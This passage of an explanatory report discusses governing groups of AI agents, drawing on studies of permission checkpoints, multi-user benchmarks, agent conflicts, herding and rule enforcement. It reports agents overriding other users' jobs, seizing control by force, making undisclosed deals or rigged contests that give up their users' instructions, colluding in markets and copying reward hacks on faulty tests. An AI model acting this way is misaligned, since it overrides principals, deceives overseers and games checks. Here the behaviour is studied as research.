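The figures from Anthropic's test are a good case for fewer interruptions. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked only six that it had allowed, so also requiring their approval would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. But they would have had to answer every routine request, which seems to make people less alert to the dangerous ones.

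Agents can ask for permission less often in several ways. An agent can work freely in a sandbox, a closed environment where its mistakes can't affect anything important. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report from Anthropic that this cut permission requests by 84%. A person can also approve a plan instead of each step, or give permission with limits. In *Options, Not Clicks*, people granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when these were limited, for example to one folder. At the relief centre, the dispatcher could let the routing agent redirect any county truck carrying food, but not one carrying medicine or people.

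On the other hand, an agent that decides when to ask may fail to ask when its judgement is wrong. This is most likely after a change, when its confidence is still based on the old conditions. A firm checkpoint doesn't depend on the agent recognising that it needs help. Automated checks can also miss what the user wanted. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that kept within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. Similarly, a rule about dangerous commands would not have stopped the routing agent from misreading the dispatcher's "vulnerable" as "oldest".

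People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people pay attention when the question is about what they want. But many of these rejections may be matters of taste, so they don't prove that people are good at spotting dangerous plans. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

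The evidence therefore favours a small number of firm checkpoints, mainly before steps that the group can't undo, with automated checks and limited permissions for the rest. At a checkpoint, the agent should restate the original instruction and the combined effect of what it is about to do. It should then wait for an answer, unless waiting is more dangerous than acting. At the relief centre, the agent could ask the dispatcher before sending the last boat or giving away the last insulin, but not before each detour. The group should set out in its rules who may move these checkpoints.

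The number of agents also has to fit the conditions. If the flood reduces the dispatcher's fan-out to three or four, she couldn't direct eight even with a faster approval screen. The county would have to pause some agents, give agents wider permissions for steps that are easy to reverse, or assign some agents to another person.

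## When each agent serves a different person

The dispatcher can pause one of the county's agents to make room for another, but she can't pause the charity's. When each agent has its own user, there may be nobody to decide whose work comes first, and agents that each do a sensible job can leave the group worse off.

Suppose the relief centre has 100 litres of diesel left for the night, and four people each have an agent that can start a pump. Clearing a flooded basement takes 50 litres, and a half-cleared basement fills up again. Clearing the clinic's medicine store is worth 10 points to the town, the care home's kitchen 6, the school's archive 3 and the football club's changing rooms 1. If all four agents start their pumps, each pump burns 25 litres and no basement gets cleared. If the first two to start get all the fuel, the town gets 10 points on average. Someone who saw all four requests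 would clear the medicine store and the kitchen, for 16 points.

This can happen even when no agent is selfish or careless. The school's agent may know only that its user wants the archive saved. If it holds back, the archive will flood, and the fuel may go to the changing rooms anyway. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes a slower version, in which each withdrawal from a shared energy reserve meets one agent's current need, but together the withdrawals leave too little for later. Checking the agents one at a time would not reveal the problem, because no single withdrawal is a mistake.

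### One agent for everyone, or one each

Paliskara and colleagues measured how much groups lose in this way. They ran 77 scenarios in four environments, using two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two GPT models (GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra) and, in some environments, Qwen3.8-max. They compared a coordinator with a peer-to-peer team and with a silent team, in which each user has an agent but the agents can't message one another. Scripts and language models simulated the users. The researchers plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

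The table shows the results for the two Claude models.

| What the users share | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: peer-to-peer team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: peer-to-peer team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A software release deadline | Value of changes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
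| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| A group order or booking | Runs that honoured one user's particular request | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

In one of the budget scenarios, four researchers share a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model produces), but their jobs need 288 million. Nadia's tests will decide whether a product launches. Viktor needs results for a paper, but his later runs add little. Omar's checks are routine, and Rosa's work can wait until Friday. All the jobs start automatically. At their planned speeds, they would use up the budget in just over five hours but need about 15 hours to finish, so if the agents do nothing, most of the budget is wasted. Even if Rosa's and Omar's agents cancelled all their jobs, Nadia's and Viktor's would still need 126 million tokens, so somebody would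 also have to drop Viktor's or Nadia's least useful runs.

In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once, but in teams of sixteen only 10% and 25% did. Larger teams also scored lower, which the researchers link to low participation, late starts and, above all, tokens used on jobs that never finished. Silent teams reached only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

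Some agents erred in the other direction by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a group that judged its agents only by the total value of finished work would reward them for overriding other people.

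In the release environment, four users each want a software fix included before a deadline, and their agents share one or two machines for testing the changes. The gap was smaller here, but the teams hardly prioritised by value. When two changes were both included, the teams put the more valuable one first in 19% to 49% of cases, no better than a random order. The coordinator did so at least 97% of the time.

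### Facts that reach the wrong agent

The clinic scenarios test whether agents can combine information as well as prioritise. Each caller has an agent, and the calendar is full, so booking an urgent patient means moving a routine appointment. In half the scenarios, a patient gives all the urgent facts in one call, while in the rest they are scattered over two to five calls. For example, a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks to postpone next week's blood test. His daughter calls another agent about her inhaler and mentions that he has started an antibiotic. The clinic advises testing on the day a patient starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin, so he needs an appointment today, but neither call alone shows this.

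Scattering the facts widened the gap between coordinator and team for most models. The gap grew from 4 percentage points to 36 for GPT-5.6-sol, from about 4 to 15 for Sonnet 5, and from 12 to 14 for Opus 5. It narrowed slightly for Qwen. As with hidden profiles, some teams never brought the facts together. But when Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose facts were scattered, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end in 80% of cases. These agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine visit.

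In the clinic, silent teams did at least as well as talking ones with every model except GPT-5.6-terra. With Opus 5, the silent teams succeeded 81% of the time and the talking teams about 70%. All the agents could read the same patient notes and calendar, so the silent teams could still share information. A good shared record may therefore help more than messaging.

For the clinic comparison, Paliskara and colleagues selected scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time. This helps to separate coordination from medical skill, but it also biases the comparison in the coordinator's favour.

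In the last environment, personal assistants place a group food order or make a shared booking. In one scenario, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. Darius, who has coeliac disease, has left a note asking the others not to spend the budget on expensive gluten-free dishes for him, since two side dishes will do. An order that respects his note costs $91.90. Across the models, the agent that placed the order had been sent the key request in 94% to 99% of cases, but had it in view in only 47% to 67%. In the rest, the message was still waiting to be read when the agent checked out. Teams honoured the request in 56% to 68% of orders when the agent had seen it, and in 19% to 36% when it hadn't.

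Agents also changed other users' orders for the worse in about two-thirds to three-quarters of runs. In more than half of the Claude runs, an agent made a baseless claim about a user. Another language model identified these claims, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones.

### Why one remedy did not fit all

For the computing budget, the researchers added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Even a lead that could only advise improved the results at every team size. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value per token, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but the largest teams still did not. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the lead's instructions warned against splitting the budget equally when that would leave every job unfinished, while the coordinator's ended with "Do your best for everyone."

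A lead was less reliable in the release environment. The table gives results for the hardest scenario, with a single test machine.

| What the team had | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 65% | 55% |
| A lead without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| The release manager's priority order | 97% | 67% |
| The order, and an instruction that the last change drop out | 83% | 95% |
| The order and a lead | 45% | 67% |
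| The order and a lead that immediately drops the last change | 95% | 96% |
| A coordinator without the order | 79% | 79% |

Knowing the priority order was enough for Opus 5, but Sonnet 5 also needed someone to stand down so that a change with no chance of release didn't use up testing time. Most of the rows with a priority order are based on only five runs per model, so small differences mean little.

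In the clinic, the problem was that agents were reluctant to move routine visits. The best set of instructions told them to check today's booked appointments before sending an urgent patient away, to act on facts they heard from relatives, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. Both beat their coordinators, though again the coordinators didn't receive the new instructions.

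Paliskara and colleagues reran group orders that had failed. Giving one lead agent the sole right to check out made almost no difference, presumably because the lead could still order before reading its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 45.5% of plain reruns, 47.4% with a lead, and 73.1% when the software blocked checkout until the agent had read all its waiting messages. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 30.3%, 29.4% and 62.3%.

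Written house rules helped less than this block seems to have, although the researchers tested the rules on fresh runs. The rules required agents to get permission before changing someone else's items, but more than 90% of harmful changes to such items still came before any message from the owner's agent.

Each remedy addressed a particular failure, so a group has to find out where its coordination fails before choosing a remedy, and someone has to be able to apply it. The users in the budget experiment told their agents to follow the lead, but at the relief centre the county can't make the charity give that instruction.

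### What a coordinator has to know

Even if a single agent usually does better, the county and the charity could share one only if it had the county's patient lists and the charity's register of families, and if both sides trusted it to keep their information private and treat them fairly. In these experiments, by contrast, the coordinators automatically received every request.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the coordinator's task as choosing the action a with the highest value of

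w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

Uᵢ(a) is how well the action serves user i, and wᵢ is the weight that user gets. The agent must also follow rules about whose instructions take precedence and who may see what. The weights have to come from outside the agent. If the county sets them, the charity may reasonably doubt that its families have been given enough weight, however well the agent calculates.

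Current models also have difficulty serving several people. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models with simulated users and found that the models followed instructions less well when users disagreed, revealed more private information as conversations went on, and were slow to ask for missing facts. They attribute these problems partly to training, which normally treats all instructions as coming from a single user.

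Separate agents can protect privacy better, but they still have to reveal some information. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), five agents each hold one person's private calendar and arrange meetings, moving existing commitments where necessary. When commitments varied in importance, GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick each scheduled about 77% of their meetings and revealed less than the other five models. But GPT-5.4 Mini caused the most avoidable disruption of the seven, and Llama 4 Maverick the least. Sending more messages didn't reliably reduce disruption.

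So an agent can reveal little and still coordinate well if it shares the right facts. For example, it can say that a Tuesday slot would be very hard to move, but not that the slot is for a medical appointment. If it says nothing, the other agents can't take the difficulty into account, and Zou and colleagues warn that the burden may then fall unfairly. Likewise, the charity's agent could tell a shared coordinator how many families need boats and how urgently, without giving their names. The coordinator would then have less private information to protect, though the county would still have to trust the numbers.

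### Instructions that cannot all be met

In most of these experiments, a good compromise existed but the agents failed to find it. One of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments had none. Three copies of the same model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and sorted them by how the conflict ended.

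Some runs ended by force, with one agent shutting the others out. Others ended in passivity, when all but one agent gave up, or in a truce that all three accepted. Some were never settled. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Some of those truces came only after one agent had won by force and then reversed what it had done.

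All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. When runs ended well, it was often because an agent realised that the others had different instructions. In many of these runs, the agents cleaned up, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

However, a truce between agents isn't necessarily an agreement between their users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest, and the losers handed over the project. They gave up their users' instructions under a deal the agents had negotiated without asking the users. In one case, the winner had looked for measures that would appear neutral but favour its own language. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the truces involved concessions like these, so the 98% figure, which measures how often the agents stopped fighting, is weak evidence of how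 well they served their users.

At the relief centre, the two agents might settle the dispute over the landing place by agreeing to alternate boats. That might be fair, but the charity may never have authorised its agent to give up half the places. The agents could instead draft this as a proposal and wait for both principals to accept it, if the water allows enough time.

### When similar agents make the same choice

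Agents can also get in one another's way without disagreeing about anything. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they all began sending requests very rapidly. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Retrying is sensible for one agent, but the queue stops working when every agent does it. Something similar has happened outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that AI programs competing to download training data have accidentally knocked small code-hosting sites offline.

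People who face the same choice tend to vary more than agents do. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) compares people and agents in a game with two identical roads. A road used by n of N drivers takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so everyone takes 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly. When 50 agents built on GPT-5.4 mini learned each day which road had been less crowded, they averaged 64 minutes. When they were also warned that many drivers might switch to that road, about 96% of them stayed on the other one, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a driver who switched would have cut a 95-minute journey to 26, but few did, even after 100 rounds.

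Groups of 20 people who received the same warning averaged 62 minutes. Some regularly took the recommended road and others regularly avoided it, so they spread out.

The researchers also put people and agents on the same roads, in 24 groups with 240 human participants.

| Group of 20 | Average for people | Average for agents | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
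| 10 people, 10 agents | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. This helped the group, but with 15 agents, those who drove for themselves had journeys little more than half as long as the agents'. If the agents had been driving for clients, those clients would have had longer journeys because the agents behaved alike. Ezaki and colleagues caution that they measured travel times in a game and did not study real users who delegate.

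The effect depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before choosing reduced the crowding, but agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning.

Having a better model may not help once others have it too. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, study a game in which players choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Suppose ordinary agents choose side A 60% of the time, and better agents spot this and choose B 80% of the time. In a group of 100, 75 ordinary agents put about 15 more choices on A than on B, and 25 better agents put about 15 more on B than on A. With more than 25 better agents, B becomes the crowded side and they start to lose. In general, if ordinary agents choose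 A with probability ½ + ε and better ones choose B with probability q, the share of better agents at which the advantage disappears is

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

In a small trial with 11 agents, the stronger model gave a slight advantage when one agent had it and none when two or three did. When six agents had it, they did worse than the agents with the weaker model. Chong and colleagues also gave each agent a private random number that it could use to vary its choices. This didn't restore the advantage, and few choices followed the number.

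*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that using a mixture of models increased overload when a shared resource was scarce. Giving similar agents different information may work better. In the road game, groups of 20 agents averaged 71 minutes when all received only the previous day's travel times, and 95 minutes when all received the warning. When five received the warning and the rest the travel times, the average was 65 minutes. But somebody has to choose the five, and their users might want to know why they received different advice.

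## How a group's rules are made, enforced and changed

Whoever decides which drivers hear the warning is making a rule for the group. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities share fisheries and irrigation water, distinguished three levels of decision. *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020) defines operational choices as the practical decisions that members make under existing rules. Collective choices set those rules, and constitutional choices determine who may take part in setting them and by what procedure.

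| Level | Examples at the relief centre |
|---|---|
| Operational choice | The routing agent picks a detour; the supplies agent holds a load until the dispatcher confirms it |
| Collective choice | Evacuation comes before food; each boat gets a 15-minute slot at the landing place |
| Constitutional choice | The charity gets a vote on landing slots; the medic decides if the dispatcher is out of reach |

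Members who lose at one level may try another, which McGinnis calls level-shifting. If the charity's agent can't get its families onto the next boat, the charity may ask for a say in the boarding order. This is possible only if the group has a higher level, which groups of agents may lack. Ruan (2026) found in *Governance by Design* that OpenClaw, a large network of independently run agents, had technical infrastructure but almost no active governance.

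### Writing a rule that software can apply

People can follow a rule such as "be careful with the medicine", but a program needs to know whom the rule binds and what counts as a breach. In 1995, Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, proposed a standard set of parts for such statements. Siddiki, Brady and Frantz (2023), in *The Institutional Grammar*, describe the current version. It could express a rule for the supplies agent like this:

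| Part | Question | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Who? | The supplies agent |
| Deontic | Must, may or must not? | Must not |
| Aim | Do what? | Release |
| Object | To what? | Prescription medicine |
| Context | When? | Before the medic has confirmed the patient |
| Or else | What follows a breach? | The dispatcher must suspend the agent's right to release stock |

The last part, the "or else", is itself a rule, and its "who" is the dispatcher. That rule could have its own "or else" in case the dispatcher does nothing. McGinnis notes that this chain of rules may simply end with an enforcer who acts out of duty or self-interest.

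Crawford and Ostrom use these parts to distinguish rules, norms and shared strategies. The full statement about medicine is a rule. Without the "or else", it would be a norm. Without the "must not" as well, it would only describe a shared strategy, something the supplies agent does because it works.

The grammar also covers definitions. The county and the charity understood "landing cleared" differently, so they needed a statement such as "'cleared' means free of debris". This statement doesn't require anyone to do anything, but it sets the meaning of a term in the other rules.

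### Institutions that run as software

An electronic institution puts such rules into a program through which the agents do their shared work. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes it as a machine-readable list of roles and norms, together with software that admits agents and applies sanctions. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) adds that these systems divide the work into scenes and specify which messages each role may send and how agents move between scenes. AMELI, a system from 2004, ran institutions of this kind. At the relief centre, a boat's agent could ask for a slot in an "allocation" scene but couldn't enter the "boarding" scene until the dispatcher had granted one. The institution can operate without information about an agent's internal workings, which suits a group that strangers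 can join.

The software can make a breach impossible, which researchers call regimentation, or leave it possible and penalise it. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) treats these penalties essentially as fines. Regimentation also blocks exceptions that the designer didn't foresee. Ghoroghi points out that in physical systems, software can refuse a command but can't control what happens next. If it refuses to let a boat leave, the water may still rise around the people waiting in it, so every refusal needs a safe fallback.

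Ghoroghi credits Pitt and colleagues (2012) with showing that electronic institutions can encode the principles Ostrom found in long-lasting communities, along with her three levels. One principle, listed in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, is that most people affected by the rules can help to change them. To encode it, a designer must turn it into conditions that a program can check. For example, a vote on slot lengths might count only if everyone with a boat was told about it. The institution is then self-organising, because its members can change its rules while it runs, using a procedure set by the rules themselves.

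### Why a fixed penalty stops working

A penalty deters only if breaking the rule doesn't pay. Let Δπ be the gain from a breach, p the chance that it leads to a penalty and S the size of the penalty. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give the condition for deterrence as

pS ≥ Δπ

Suppose a boat that jumps the queue at the landing place saves 10 minutes, and the centre catches a quarter of the boats that do this and makes them wait. Queue-jumping loses time on average only if the wait exceeds 10 / 0.25 = 40 minutes. The county sets the wait at 50 minutes, so a boat that jumps the queue saves 10 minutes but loses an average of 12.5.

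Then the water rises, the queue gets longer, and jumping it saves 16 minutes. The penalty wait must now exceed 64 minutes to deter offenders. With a 50-minute penalty, an offender gains 3.5 minutes on average, even though the rule is the same and the landing is watched as closely as before. If the flood also takes staff away and the centre detects only 15% of breaches, the penalty must exceed 107 minutes.

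A very high penalty from the start would avoid this, but it would also deter justified breaches. A boat with a badly injured passenger might save 30 minutes by going first. With a one-in-four chance of detection, a 50-minute penalty averages 12.5 minutes, so the boat would risk it, but a 150-minute penalty averages 37.5 minutes and would deter it. Mistakes by the centre also raise the penalty needed to deter breaches. If the centre detects a quarter of breaches but also penalises 5% of the boats that kept to their slots, obeying the rule is less attractive, and the penalty has to exceed 16 / (0.25 − 0.05) = 80 minutes.

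The county could instead tie the penalty to the gain. A penalty of five times the minutes saved deters breaches however long the queue gets, as long as the centre detects more than a fifth of them, so the rule can stay the same when the queue changes.

### Why rules can also change too fast

Revising the penalty after every change in the queue would create a different problem. An agent that learns from experience has to incur a penalty before it can respond to it, and if a quarter of breaches are detected, 42% of agents would go undetected three times in a row. If the penalty changed after every three breaches, many agents would never incur the current one. The county can announce the size of the penalty, but agents will probably learn how often it is applied only by seeing what happens to them and to others.

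The county also needs time to learn whether its rule works. Suppose boats break the rule on 10% of trips and the county sees every breach. It would find two or more breaches in 26% of ten-trip samples. If it tightened the rule after every such sample, it would often be reacting to chance, as the routing agent with a short memory did.

Researchers have built programs that revise rules from such evidence while a system is running. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, simulate a ring road with a speed limit. The city wants short journeys and few stationary cars, and each driver has a maximum fine they are willing to pay for speeding. In one example, 60% of drivers would pay up to 2, 30% would pay up to 3, and 10% wouldn't pay anything. A fine of 1 leaves 90% of drivers with a reason to speed, a fine between 2 and 3 leaves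 30%, and a fine above 3 leaves none.

Before changing the fine, the program checks whether the rule still helps, because enforcing an unhelpful rule more strictly makes things worse. It learns how likely the city is to meet its goals when drivers obey the rule and when they don't, separately for light and heavy traffic and for clear and blocked roads. In the simulation, the researchers' methods found good fines faster than methods that ignored this information.

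An open group seldom knows what its members are willing to pay, so the program in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell’Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) revises rules using only records of behaviour. In a motorway simulation, a rule might ban speeds above 70 km/h from the second kilometre to the seventh. An evaluator labels each recorded journey good or bad according to its emissions and duration, and the program looks for a version of the rule that forbids more of the bad journeys and fewer of the good ones. Checking whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, and so too hard in general, so the program only looks for a better one. The revised rules were significantly more accurate than the originals.

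Neither program assesses the goals it is given. If the evaluator at the relief centre counts only the number of people moved per hour, the revised rule may leave stretcher cases until last. The program can't determine whether that is acceptable.

### Penalties against collusion

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, that instructions alone don't reliably constrain agents under pressure, so the rules should also exist outside the agents, where they can change the agents' incentives. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in January 2026 on coordination that benefits a group's members and harms everyone else.

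The experiment used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two language-model agents ran competing firms that sold the same two products. The firms couldn't message each other, but in earlier research such agents had learned to divide the market, with each firm concentrating on one product. The new experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with the others.

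The researchers ran 90 markets with no rule against collusion, 90 with a written ban in every prompt, and 90 with a governance graph. This graph is a public list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. Every firm starts as active. If output figures suggest collusion, the firm can receive a warning, then a fine and finally a suspension from the market. Fines are 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Firms can also move back towards active status, because warnings expire and firms earn credits for competing again. One program looks for evidence and another applies the penalties, and neither uses a language model.

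| Result | No rule | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Markets with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Markets with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement was part of how the graph worked, since 81 of the 90 markets had at least one penalty or warning, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total.

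This is good evidence that enforcement can work where a written ban fails, but some of the effect may be an artefact of how collusion was measured. The detector looked for concentrated markets and specialised firms, and the collusion score measures the same two things, so firms could have learned to avoid the pattern without competing much harder. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests a real change, but the fines may explain part of the fall. Firms under the graph also received a notice about their own status every round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the reminders. The researchers tuned the penalties in advance and then fixed them, so the results don't show how well the graph would work after a shock.

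### Agents that write their own laws

In GovSim-SelfGovern, five language-model agents run a simulated fishery for up to 12 rounds and write their own rules (Rehm, 2026, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*). After each round's fishing, the remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and is permanently out if its catch and savings don't cover this.

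After fishing, the agents discuss the situation and can propose laws as short Python programs. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings among members and the common treasury, or remove a member. The software tries each law on a copy of the fishery and returns faulty ones for up to two repairs. The agents then see a summary of each law's effects and vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round.

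Rehm tested eight models, with five runs each, in three versions of the fishery. The main measure is the share of runs that reached round 12 without anyone starving. (A run can count as a success even if the agents voted to remove someone.)

| Fishery | Sustainable catch, against a need of 35 | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Under strain | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
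| Fatal | Falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, self-government raised the number of successful runs from 21 in 40 to 30 in 40, a gain of 22.5 percentage points. A gain this large would be unlikely by chance in a single comparison (p = 0.035), but Rehm made six comparisons, and the gain is not statistically significant after correcting for that (p = 0.21). Under fatal scarcity, self-government made little difference, as one group in 40 succeeded with laws and none did without them.

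The fatal fishery can feed four agents but not five, so unless the group has savings, somebody has to leave or starve. The agents proposed laws to remove members but rarely passed them. Across all three fisheries, laws whose preview named a member for removal made up 17% of proposals, and only 1.6% of them passed, while 35% of proposed catch limits did. In the fatal fishery, 91 of the 118 removal proposals went further than necessary and would have removed at least two members at once.

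Rehm tried three changes to the fatal fishery. Letting the agents reason at length raised the success rate to 27.5%, and all 11 successful groups had removed members. Starting the treasury with 100 units also raised the rate to 27.5%, but ten of the 11 groups that succeeded this way kept all five members by sharing out the savings. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the rate only to 15%, not a significant improvement. That agent passed fewer laws than the voting groups did, so this is a poor test of whether rule by one agent works.

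The information shown on the ballot also had a large effect. Rehm took one law from a run and asked agents to vote on different versions of it. Only 8% voted for a version that would remove a member immediately, where the preview named that member. When the removal would come only in a later crisis, and the preview therefore showed no effects, 55% voted for it. Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when they explained their vote on the deferred version, so they hadn't simply missed the clause. Showing them the full code instead of a summary lowered approval of both versions but left a wide gap, with 4% for immediate removal and 35% for deferred removal.

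Removal is the obvious remedy in the fishery, and five agents with one resource are much simpler than a working organisation. But the voting result probably matters outside the fishery too. At the relief centre, a proposal to "limit boarding if fuel runs short" might pass easily at noon, then result in the care home being left behind at six.

### When practice changes but the rule does not

McGinnis distinguishes rules on paper from rules in use, which are the ones people follow. The rules in use can come to differ from the written ones without any vote. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how quickly this can happen among agents, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and no people.

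The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, one of which contained a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that returns the answer a particular test expects. Agents who couldn't complete the task had to stop and explain why. Working alone, 7% of the agents cheated.

Agents working in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier programs. The software marked a program "accepted" if it passed the tests, one of which was faulty. All the agents had the same written rule, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

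Copying of cheats fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had later withdrawn their acceptance. When an AI reviewer decided what to accept, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Enforcement after the fact may therefore not be enough if the record still shows others how to pass the test by cheating.

Timing also mattered. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody's work had a label, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Three rounds later, 30% of the agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents had posted warnings.

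The habit of breaking the rule partly carried over to new work. When agents started a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those whose first record had shown an accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so replacing an agent may remove most of the habit.

These results don't hold for every model. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. The task was also harsher than most work because it left no honest way to pass. Still, groups often can't meet a target without breaking a rule. If the supplies agent must wait for confirmation but the dispatcher is too busy to give it, one agent may release a load anyway. Once the board marks that load "delivered", the others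 have an example to follow. The county should either correct the entry quickly or change a rule that nobody can keep.

### Who should hold the power to amend

The best argument for letting only people change the rules is that they live with the consequences and can be held responsible for them. Agents' views on grave matters can also depend heavily on wording. In Rehm's fatal fishery, 91% of agents voted for their own removal after reading one sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% did after reading one about self-interest. A rule about who gets a seat on the last boat shouldn't depend on such a change in wording. Agents may also bargain away what their users want, as some did in the truces described in the last section. However, people are slow, and until the right official answers, the 50-minute penalty stays in force and jumping the queue still brings an advantage.

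Agents are well suited to proposing rule changes for people to ratify, because they can follow every boat, notice that breaches have risen, draft several remedies and test each one on yesterday's records. This works only if people understand what they are approving, and they have limited time to review it. Rehm's voters were agents, so the effect of the ballot may differ for people, but the volunteers who reviewed approval requests also let more unsafe actions through when they saw only a short description. A proposal should therefore include its expected effects both today and in a bad case, and the names of the people who would lose by it.

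Without human involvement, agents can change a rule in seconds, at any hour, which may be essential if conditions change faster than a person can reply. The gain under abundance suggests that agents can sometimes govern themselves usefully, and the ring-road program shows that software can sensibly adjust a penalty towards a fixed goal. But agents may rewrite the rules that bind them for their own convenience, or at the expense of people who have no agent in the discussion.

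Ghoroghi offers a test for dividing this power, adapted from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. A rule should be hard to amend if the worst harm from making it easy to amend, often to people who are absent, exceeds the worst harm from rigidity and delay. In one of Ghoroghi's examples, a tenant's agent may relax the agreed temperature range by up to one degree, but changing the limits of that power requires a more demanding procedure.

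On this test, the relief centre's agents could set the length of landing slots between 10 and 20 minutes by themselves, because a poor choice wastes a few minutes and they can reverse it. They could propose a new boarding order, but the dispatcher would have to approve it, and it would lapse at midnight unless she renewed it. Only people should decide who may be left behind, who has a vote and what powers the agents have. If agents could expand their own powers, they could get around the other limits.

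This division is a judgement, since neither Rehm nor Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested people as rule-makers. It also assumes that someone has the right to set the limits. The county can set them for its own two agents, but they bind the charity's agent only if the charity agrees.

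## Governance when no one controls all the agents

Much of what the county can do depends on whether the charity agrees. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sort groups of agents by the minimum governance that any two of them share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common set of rules. An open environment has no central authority, and the only shared rules are those that participants have chosen to adopt.

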